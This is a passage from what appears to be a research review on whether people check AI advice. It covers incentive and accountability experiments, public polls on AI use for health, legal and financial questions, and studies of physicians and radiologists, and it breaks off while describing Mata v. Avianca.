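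Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) ran the study most like an experiment on AI advice among those that Camerer and Hogarth describe. Participants saw students' grades and predicted which students had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, told them its accuracy and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants with no bonus mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The difference is small, but it suggests that paying people for accuracy can make them more likely to reject advice that is better than their own judgment, which researchers on AI advice call underreliance.

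In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger sums. They had 1,236 students in Nairobi work on problems that people often get wrong in predictable ways. Everyone first did two problems for no bonus, then two of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 if they solved a randomly chosen one of those two correctly. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

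In one problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. In another kind of problem, people had to work out which cards they must turn over to test whether a rule is true. The researchers used an abstract version and a more familiar one about under-age drinking, and also included the bat-and-ball puzzle.

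| Problem | Right, $1.30 | Right, $130 | Seconds, $1.30 | Seconds, $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% | 157 | 213 |
| Rare disease or event, in percentages | 11% | 8% | 303 | 445 |
| The same, in whole numbers with a diagram | 25% | 33% | 369 | 560 |
| Cards, abstract rule | 19% | 14% | 175 | 227 |
| Cards, drinking rule | 59% | 62% | 106 | 135 |

Across all the tasks, people offered the larger bonus took 39% longer, but they were clearly more accurate only on the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In another task, people estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which influenced them about as much when the bonus was $130 as when it was $1.30. Sixty-eight researchers and students had predicted, on average, that the small bonus would improve performance by 25% and the large one by another 25%.

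Across the five kinds of problem in the table, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher with a $1.30 incentive than with none. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unpaid problems always came first. Raising the incentive a hundredfold, to $130, went with a further gain of only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Enke and colleagues suggest that solving many of these problems requires looking at them in the right way, which people don't discover just by thinking longer. But their participants had to work everything out for themselves, whereas someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can often look it up or ask an expert, and a large enough sum might persuade them to do that. So these results apply best to people who check an AI's answer by redoing the reasoning in their heads.

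The Nairobi results also help to interpret Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, which combined a bonus with feedback. On puzzles without the chatbot, people who got both were about 22 points more accurate than people who got neither. In Nairobi, on similar puzzles and without feedback, people with $130 at stake were only about 10 points more accurate than those with $1.30. The participants and most of the puzzles were different, but it seems unlikely that 20 cents and a lottery ticket, without the feedback, would have raised accuracy twice as much as a month's income did. Camerer and Hogarth also doubted that incentives would do much unless people learned how good their earlier decisions had been.

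### Paying people to work alone

A bonus for accuracy gives people no particular reason to do the work themselves, because an AI's right answer earns as much as their own. Holstein and colleagues therefore tested an extra payment, θ, for solving a problem alone and getting it right. In their model, a person now accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

As before, P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is effort, and γ + β measures the stakes. If the payment θ equals λ/P_H, it exactly makes up for the effort, and the person accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as she is.

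The person in the earlier example is right 85% of the time alone, with effort worth 0.05 and stakes of 0.10. A payment of about 0.06 raises her threshold for accepting the AI's answers from 0.35 to 0.85, so she stops accepting answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time. A payment of 0.12 would raise the threshold to 1.37, so she would work alone even if the AI were never wrong, and would make more mistakes than if she had accepted its answers.

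Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. They could accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves by picking one of 16 categories on the next screen. The researchers chose ten photographs on which the AI did better than people, ten on which it did worse, and ten on which they did about equally well.

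One group, the 60 people mentioned earlier, earned 6p for each right answer, however they got it. The second group earned 3p for each right answer and another 3p if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. The third group also earned 3p for each right answer, but their bonus for solving was 6p and applied only to the half of the photographs on which the AI had low confidence. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

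| Photographs | Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| | Final answer right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI did better | Accepted the AI's answer | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Final answer right | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| About equal | Accepted the AI's answer | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| | Final answer right | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
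| People did better | Accepted the AI's answer | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| | Final answer right | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy hardly changed, partly because many people with the fixed bonus seem to have chosen "solve" and then entered the AI's answer anyway. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right about a photograph, accepting its answer earns 80% of 3p, or 2.4p on average. Choosing "solve" and entering the same answer earns 80% of 6p, or 4.8p, for one more click. One participant said they would tend to do the task themselves to get the bonus even if the AI was right.

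After choosing "solve", people gave the same final answer as the AI in 45.4% of cases with the fixed bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% with no bonus. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, since people who work carefully will often reach the AI's answer themselves. Holstein and colleagues don't say what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all photographs, part of the increase is automatic, because people with a bonus chose "solve" much more often. The rates among photographs people chose to solve would then be about 52%, 40% and 35%, which would still suggest copying, but on a smaller scale.

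The results on the photographs where the AI did better also suggest copying. People with a bonus accepted its answers much less often on these photographs, yet gave slightly more right answers. If they had really been ignoring better advice, they should have given fewer right answers.

Someone who chose "solve" but copied the AI's answer was still relying on it, so reliance fell by less than the table suggests. Choosing "solve" also doesn't show that a person checked the AI's answer, since she may have remembered it and clicked on it.

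The figures for all photographs may exaggerate even the fall in how often people pressed "accept". With the fixed bonus, the overall rate of 13.0% is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of photograph, which couldn't happen with an ordinary average. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to people whose rates they could estimate more precisely, and their method gave extra weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted. A simple average of the three kinds still shows a large fall, from about 48% with no bonus to 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

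The differences in accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report both overall differences as highly significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a p-value of about 0.6. The weights probably made the sample look larger than it was. Even the most promising result, the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people did better than the AI, would normally have a p-value of about 0.17.

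People with the targeted bonus were more accurate than people with no bonus, by 1.3 points on the photographs that carried the bonus and by 1.0 points on the rest. Holstein and colleagues argue that the bonus worked by directing effort to where it was useful, because only the first improvement was significant, but the two improvements are almost the same size. People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and got through fewer photographs in the five minutes (23.6 on average, compared with 25.4 with no bonus).

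Targeting the bonus is still sensible, because an employer gains nothing by paying people to redo work that the AI does well. But it requires the AI's confidence to be a good guide to whether it is right. A targeted bonus also draws attention to the doubtful answers, so the experiment can't show whether the money itself mattered or whether a warning beside the same photographs would have worked as well, although everyone could already see the AI's confidence.

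### Penalties for wrong answers

People in the photograph experiment were not penalized for wrong answers. In the model, a penalty has the same effect as a missed reward, except that it also affects whether a person should answer at all. If there is no penalty for leaving a blank, she should answer whenever her chance of being right is above β/(γ + β), where β is the penalty for a wrong answer and γ is the reward for a right one. With no penalty for a wrong answer, she should always guess. If the penalty is as large as the reward, as in the film experiments, the threshold is 50%.

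Camerer and Hogarth couldn't say how people respond to losing money compared with earning it, because university ethics committees usually object to experiments in which participants lose their own money. Researchers can instead give participants money first and then deduct from it, but participants may not feel that the money is theirs.

The review does describe one warning about harsh penalties. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) studied people learning a repeated decision by trial and error, and varied how severely errors were penalized. When the penalties were severe, adding incentives made people experiment more and perform worse overall. The task required people to discover a rule, so the finding may not apply to someone checking a chatbot's answer.

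Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that gives people AI advice and varies the penalty for wrong answers. They planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in three rounds of 30 pictures. Each person starts a round with $4.50, gains $0.25 for each right answer and loses a fixed amount for each wrong one. The AI's recommendation is right two-thirds of the time.

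| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to make answering worthwhile | Average gain from following the AI | Value of correcting an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | 33% | 12.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| $0.25 | 50% | 8.3 cents | 50 cents |
| $0.375 | 60% | 4.2 cents | 62.5 cents |

At every penalty size, following the AI is therefore better than leaving a blank, but a person gains more by counting the objects herself and correcting a mistake when the penalty is larger.

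The AI is available in only one of the first two rounds. Before the third round, people say how much they would pay to have it. The researchers predict that people will pay more when the penalty is larger, because help with accuracy is then worth more. If people turn away from AI as the stakes rise, as the third view suggests, they might offer less.

The trial also has separate buttons for seeing the AI's recommendation and for filling it in as the answer, so it records two actions that most studies combine. The record still doesn't show every check, because someone who counts the objects first, sees that the AI agrees and presses the second button would look much like someone who never counted. The researchers also ask participants how accurate they think the AI is, which would help separate people who don't care about errors from people who don't expect any.

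The range of stakes is narrow, since tripling the penalty raises the value of correcting an error by only two-thirds, from 37.5 to 62.5 cents. The trial has about 133 people at each penalty, so it can reliably detect a difference between two groups in how much the AI helps them only if that difference is at least about five percentage points. The researchers planned to finish collecting data on 7 October 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September, lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

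### Having to answer for a decision

People can also have something at stake without money being involved, such as when they are accountable, meaning they expect to have to justify their decisions or performance to somebody else. Psychologists studied how accountability affects people's use of automation long before chatbots, and distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't point it out. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The man with the tablets would make an omission error if the chatbot left out an important warning and he didn't notice.

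In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), automation bias depended on what participants were accountable for, and was lower among those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable.

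Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors, so the study is evidence about checking as well as reliance. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little to the accountability they felt.

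The researchers looked for this second pattern only after the experiment, and it is a correlation. A strong sense of accountability may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. The pattern still fits the distinction between assigned and perceived stakes, because how accountable the pilots felt predicted their behaviour better than what the experimenters had told them.

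Accountability can also discourage checking if people have to justify only some of their decisions. Suppose an insurance company lets its staff accept an AI's decision on a claim with one click, but requires a written explanation whenever they override it. An employee thinks that 10% of the AI's decisions are wrong and that a check would catch 60% of the errors. A wrong decision would cost her £40 in lost bonus, and she considers the effort of a check equivalent to losing £2. Without the written explanation, a check is worth £2.40 to her on average, so she makes it. If she considers the effort of writing the explanation equivalent to losing £10, each error she corrects saves her only £30. The check is then worth £1.80, so she skips it. If the company asked for an explanation of every decision, overriding the AI would take no extra effort, and checking would be worthwhile again.

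## What people do with AI answers about their own health, legal problems and money

The man with the tablets needs no bonus to care about the right answer, because his own health is at stake. Many people now ask chatbots questions like his. Pollsters have often asked whether people use and trust AI, but much less often whether they check its answers.

### Polls on health

Several organisations have recently polled the US public on AI and health. KFF, a health-policy research group, ran one poll in February and March (KFF, 2026) and a larger one in May (KFF, 2026). Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a survey by the polling company Gallup. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports the newest of these polls, from June.

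| Poll | Adults surveyed | Used AI for health | Also asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese, Oct–Dec 2025 | Over 5,500 | 25% | Trust, skipped visits |
| KFF, Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | 32% in the past year | Trust, seeing a doctor afterwards |
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | 29% at least monthly | Confidence in telling true from false |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | 34% for at least one of eight reasons | Whether it helped |

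These figures depend heavily on the wording. In KFF's May poll, another 31% of adults said they used AI for health "occasionally", so about 60% used it at least sometimes. Pew's figure a month later was 34%. Perhaps people are more willing to admit to occasional use than to pick a specific reason from a list.

In May, KFF came closest to asking about checking, but it asked only people who used social media for health information. Of those, 36% said they followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time to verify what they had read, and 35% consulted another online source. KFF's questionnaire has no matching question about AI, so these figures don't show how often people check AI answers.

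KFF found that 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) gives 56% as the share of AI users, not of all adults. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, the figure was 69%. Someone who expects to recognise a false answer on sight has less reason to look it up.

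### Seeing a doctor afterwards

In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice said they followed up with a professional. Some of these visits must have tested what the AI had said, but chatbot logs would not record them. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and then calls a pharmacist leaves the same chat log as someone who simply takes the pill.

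But not everyone who sees a doctor after asking a chatbot is checking its answer. They may already have had an appointment, or may never mention what the chatbot said. Raynes and Maese found that, among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards. Those who turn to AI afterwards may be checking the doctor's advice rather than the chatbot's. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information, so many people already have something to compare the chatbot's answer with when they ask.

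A chatbot's answer can also affect whether people see a doctor. In KFF's earlier poll, 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care. PBS interviewed one user, Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment needs an appointment. Wilson sometimes works 70-hour weeks and doesn't always have time for an appointment if the problem feels minor.

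This is close to the rule for when checking is worthwhile, but the chatbot also influences how serious the problem seems, and so how important it seems to check the answer. If it wrongly calls a symptom minor, the user sees much less reason to go to a doctor.

False reassurance is therefore less likely to be discovered than a false alarm. Imagine that 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor. The symptom is serious for 100 of them, and the chatbot is right about 90% of both the serious and the minor cases, so it wrongly reassures 10 people and wrongly alarms 90. Suppose 80% of the people it alarms see a doctor, but only 20% of those it reassures do. Doctors who make no mistakes would then correct 72 of the 90 false alarms but only 2 of the 10 false reassurances.

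In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Some were no doubt right to stay at home. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so at least 10% skipped a visit without strongly trusting that information. Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit, which looks too high. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

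People may also skip the doctor because a visit takes too much time or money. In KFF's earlier poll, 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health, and 21% had done so without following up. That is about 58% of the users under 30, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they didn't have a regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those over 50.

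In the rule's terms, checking with a doctor has a high cost c for these people, however much their health matters to them. They may not compensate by being more suspicious of AI answers. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, who are the least able to ask a doctor whether the AI is right.

### Money and legal problems

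The evidence on money is also mostly about use and trust. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a study by Gallup and Edward Jones, a company that sells financial advice. Gallup surveyed 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over in March and April, according to Georgia CEO's *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026). Three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had asked AI, or about one adult in seven.

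Only 3% of American adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, compared with roughly a quarter for financial advisers. In a TD Bank survey covered in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, 62% trusted AI to give honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously. People evidently want more assurance before they let AI make decisions for them. These figures don't measure whether people check the information it gives them.

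Kemp also compares people by how well their finances support the life they want. Among those who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of the financially fulfilled, while 14% of the stressed and 60% of the fulfilled had used a professional adviser. A bad loan would probably hurt a stressed household more, yet stressed people used advisers less. This is weak evidence about how people respond to stakes, because advisers charge fees and often prefer clients with money to invest.

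Professional advice can be an even more expensive check on a legal question. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her £800 deposit. She thinks the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a £150 solicitor would catch 90% of errors. By the rule given earlier, the solicitor is worth paying only if a mistake would cost her more than about £1,667. A free advice line that caught as many errors and took £5 worth of her time would be worth ringing if a mistake would cost her more than about £56. With £800 at stake, she should ring the advice line but not pay the solicitor.

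### When a web search is one click away

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne used a browser extension to log the pages people visited, rather than relying, as polls do, on what people remember and are willing to say. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could click a button below the chatbot to open a Google search, or use any other source they liked.

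Most people checked either on every question or on none. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one page from a non-AI source on all six questions, and 63 never opened one. The other 54 did so on some questions but not others.

People were about equally likely to open a non-AI page whether the question was about finance, geography, law or biology (54% to 56%). But the questions were all trivia, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and each was worth the same 10p. The study shows how strong people's habits are when little depends on the answer, and people who don't check trivia might still check an answer about a drug interaction.

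People were more likely to open a non-AI page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the cost-benefit view predicts. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one. The researchers measured trust after the task, though, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just found a wrong answer while searching.

All this searching didn't clearly help, since people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The question people found hardest suggests why. They had to say in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France did so. The chatbot wrongly gave 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access without calling it a basic right. Anyone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to support 2000. The tenant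 could make the same kind of mistake if she found a rule that applied in another country or had since changed.

People probably check a chatbot's answers less at home than they did in this study. Most of those who began the study quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort. The researchers also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. That is a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but some of them may have been using the chatbot as they do at home.

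### Medical questions without a patient

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers picked questions that most people couldn't answer from memory or with a single search. Everyone could use any source. Some people worked without AI, while others saw answers, with links, from what they believed was an AI search engine. Those answers were wrong for half of the questions.

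| | No AI | AI answers, stated plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Said they used their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% |
| Right overall | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 |

The drop from 92.9% to 19.1% suggests that most people who had an AI answer didn't look for independent evidence. It doesn't show a drop in checking, because people without AI had no answer to check and were searching for one. People with AI accepted 67% of the wrong answers, although people without AI would have got about 35% of the same questions wrong anyway. So the AI seems to have added about 32 percentage points of error on those questions, and it didn't save time.

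In another group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". People said they had done their own search on 34.1% of these answers and 23.0% of the others. A reason to doubt the AI seems to have led people to check more, as with the error warning in the job-applicant experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. The phrases were added at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people got 52.0% of questions right if the answer had such a phrase and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, the phrases lowered people's accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. An impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like" had no clear effect on searching.

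Although the subject was serious, the participants had little at stake. They earned $5 however many questions they got right, and none of the questions was about their own symptoms. Kim and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they seek information about their own illness, so the study doesn't show whether the man with the tablets would search more often than its participants did.

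### What people say they checked

Kim and colleagues asked people what they had based their answers on and also recorded their clicks. Across the three groups that saw AI answers, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases but clicked on a link in only 31% to 35%, so roughly half of these claims were made without clicking a link.

Some of these people may have meant only that they had read the list of links, so they weren't necessarily lying. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. But a pollster who asked the same people whether they read an AI's sources would get about twice the rate that their clicks show. Users in the survey by Warren and colleagues who named important subject matter as a reason for double-checking could also be reporting more checking than they do.

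People may also misjudge how selectively they check AI answers. When Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking that depended on the circumstances, and 33 said they always checked. Browser records show that 82 people opened non-AI pages every time and 54 did so some of the time. Many of the 115 must therefore have opened such pages either every time or never. People who tell pollsters that they check when it matters may believe this but still check out of habit.

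### Asking a second chatbot

Some people check one AI's answer by asking another. In the same experiment, people who visited more AI sources were more accurate when the original chatbot was right (p = 0.019), but not clearly more accurate when it was wrong (p = 0.329). The extra sources seem to have reassured people about right answers, but there is no good evidence that they helped people catch wrong ones.

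Even the overall gain may not have come from the second AI. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate than people who consulted fewer, but when someone consulted more than usual on a particular question, they were no more accurate on that question. The researchers suggest checking answers with other AI tools as an alternative to web search, which seems optimistic given these results.

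A second chatbot is a weak check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only 1% of questions, and when they agree, the shared answer has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If they are both wrong on 6% of questions, because they learned from similar text or found the same misleading page, that chance is about 6.5%, and the second chatbot exposes only four in ten of the first one's errors. The user can't tell from the agreement whether the errors are independent.

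The researchers wrote most of the trivia questions around conflicting sources that confuse both chatbots and AI search summaries. Questions about drugs or tenancy law may confuse different chatbots less often. A pharmacist or a drug leaflet is still likely to be a better check, because neither depends on what the chatbot found.

### Comparing one user with another

None of these polls and experiments tracked the same people across both trivial questions and serious questions of their own. A survey can compare people who ask AI about serious matters with people who don't, but the two groups probably differ in how much they trust AI, which also affects how much they check its answers.

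Comparing people who ask AI serious questions with people who don't can be misleading. Ana and Ben are imaginary users. Ana trusts her chatbot and asks it equal numbers of trivial and serious questions. She checks 10% of the trivial answers and 30% of the serious ones, or 20% overall. Ben distrusts chatbots, asks only trivial questions, and checks half of the answers. A survey would find that Ana checks less than half as often as Ben, and readers might conclude that higher stakes make people careless, even though Ana checks three times as often when the question is serious. A record of her questions over a few months would show this, provided it included checks made outside the chatbot, such as calls to her pharmacist.

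## What doctors, lawyers and finance professionals do with AI advice at work

The man with the tablets might ring his doctor to check what a chatbot told him, and the doctor might ask an AI before answering. If the doctor passes on the AI's answer without checking it, the call is a much weaker check than the man thinks.

Doctors, lawyers and auditors often work on serious questions, but they don't always have something to lose by getting them wrong. When a doctor diagnoses a written case for a study, a mistake can't hurt a patient or lead to a complaint, as it could in a clinic.

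### Wrong advice about written cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, conducted in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on how to use language models and judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

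Physicians who got recommendations with deliberate errors in some cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who got the unaltered recommendations. The statistically adjusted gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. That gap is averaged over all cases, including three in which neither group saw deliberate errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

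Using the AI was optional, and the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so the result isn't easily explained by their being forced to use it or by a very tight deadline. The training evidently didn't fully protect them, but it's unclear from the trial whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. The scores are evidence about how much the physicians relied on the AI, not about whether they checked its answers.

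Experiments in radiology suggest that experience at least partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, and some of the markings were false alarms.

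| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the fall includes any help that the right suggestions gave. Each brain-scan figure comes from only 30 readings. Still, the pattern is similar in both experiments, and stakes can't explain it, because they were no higher for the experienced readers than for the novices. The experienced readers were probably better at finding errors when they looked at an image (a higher q in the checking rule), and they may also have been more suspicious of the AI.

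A tool can mislead people in this way and still improve their average accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that was right more than about a quarter of the time would help on balance. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so the AI would have to be right about 42% of the time to help them. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy could easily miss that its staff rarely catch the AI's mistakes.

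### Reading the sources and missing the error

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After giving a first answer, the physicians saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They had to mark whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

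Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI. Because every physician answered alone first, some of that gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. The more useful results come from cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician found a supporting passage | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician first wrong: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
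| AI wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row shows how well the check worked in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. In 25 of them, the physician correctly found no support for the wrong answer and nearly always kept the right one. In the other 23, the physician thought a passage supported the wrong answer and usually gave up the right one. So the check caught only about half of these errors, though physicians mostly acted sensibly on what they thought they had found.

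Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians didn't reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences, so physicians could find them easily. Higher stakes might have led physicians to read more carefully, but the study can't show whether that would have helped, because it offered no bonus and involved no patients. The researchers also asked the physicians not to consult other sources, though a worried doctor at work could.

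The figures also don't prove that the passages changed anyone's mind. Physicians saw the AI's answer before they judged its sources, so those who already found it convincing may have read support into passages that gave none. The percentages in the bottom row are also imprecise because there were only 48 such cases.

### Real patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers saw real patients, wrote a care plan for each, received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician then saw each patient independently and decided on the treatment, so the workers' mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. The study covered 660 visits, and the physicians considered a third of the patients seriously ill.

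The researchers had trained the health workers to treat the AI's advice as possibly wrong and adopt only what they agreed with. The workers followed about a third of its recommendations and changed their planned prescriptions for 54% of patients. But they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This looks more like general distrust than successful checking, although the physician's plan is an imperfect standard because physicians make mistakes too.

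Academic doctors who read only the written notes preferred the plans made with AI, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. A supervisor who checks an AI-assisted plan from the notes alone may therefore overrate it.

Clinicians at clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health have used AI advice while treating patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 responses from the clinics' AI, and the physicians judged that 115 contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians seemed to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, or 58% altogether. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

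The 58% figure may overstate how often clinicians deferred to bad advice. In 37 of its responses, the AI erred by leaving out an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who independently missed the same diagnosis would have the same gap in their notes as one who trusted the AI.

There is also evidence of the opposite mistake at the same clinics. A later version of the tool showed a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's notes as a critical concern. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, experts reviewed the advice that came with 1,000 of these alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

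The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, most of these must have been failures to follow reasonable advice, which is closer to underreliance than to overreliance. Clinicians didn't always follow good advice even though the patients were real and a red alert means that a great deal may depend on the decision. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show whether clinicians took them more seriously than the yellow alerts for minor problems.

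The trial found no clear difference in treatment failure rates (2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without), though failures were too rare to rule out a modest benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at Penda, found that clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinics had to actively encourage clinicians to use the tool to get that result. Neither study shows how often clinicians checked the advice, because medical notes record clinicians' decisions but not what they looked up.

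Specialists can also give too little weight to good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, even though a misleading shadow on an X-ray can lead both to make the same mistake.

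### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who submit AI errors to a court can lose money, clients and their reputations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, an airline argued that a passenger had sued too late over an injury from a serving cart. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help, and it supplied several that didn't exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief that cited them without looking them up.

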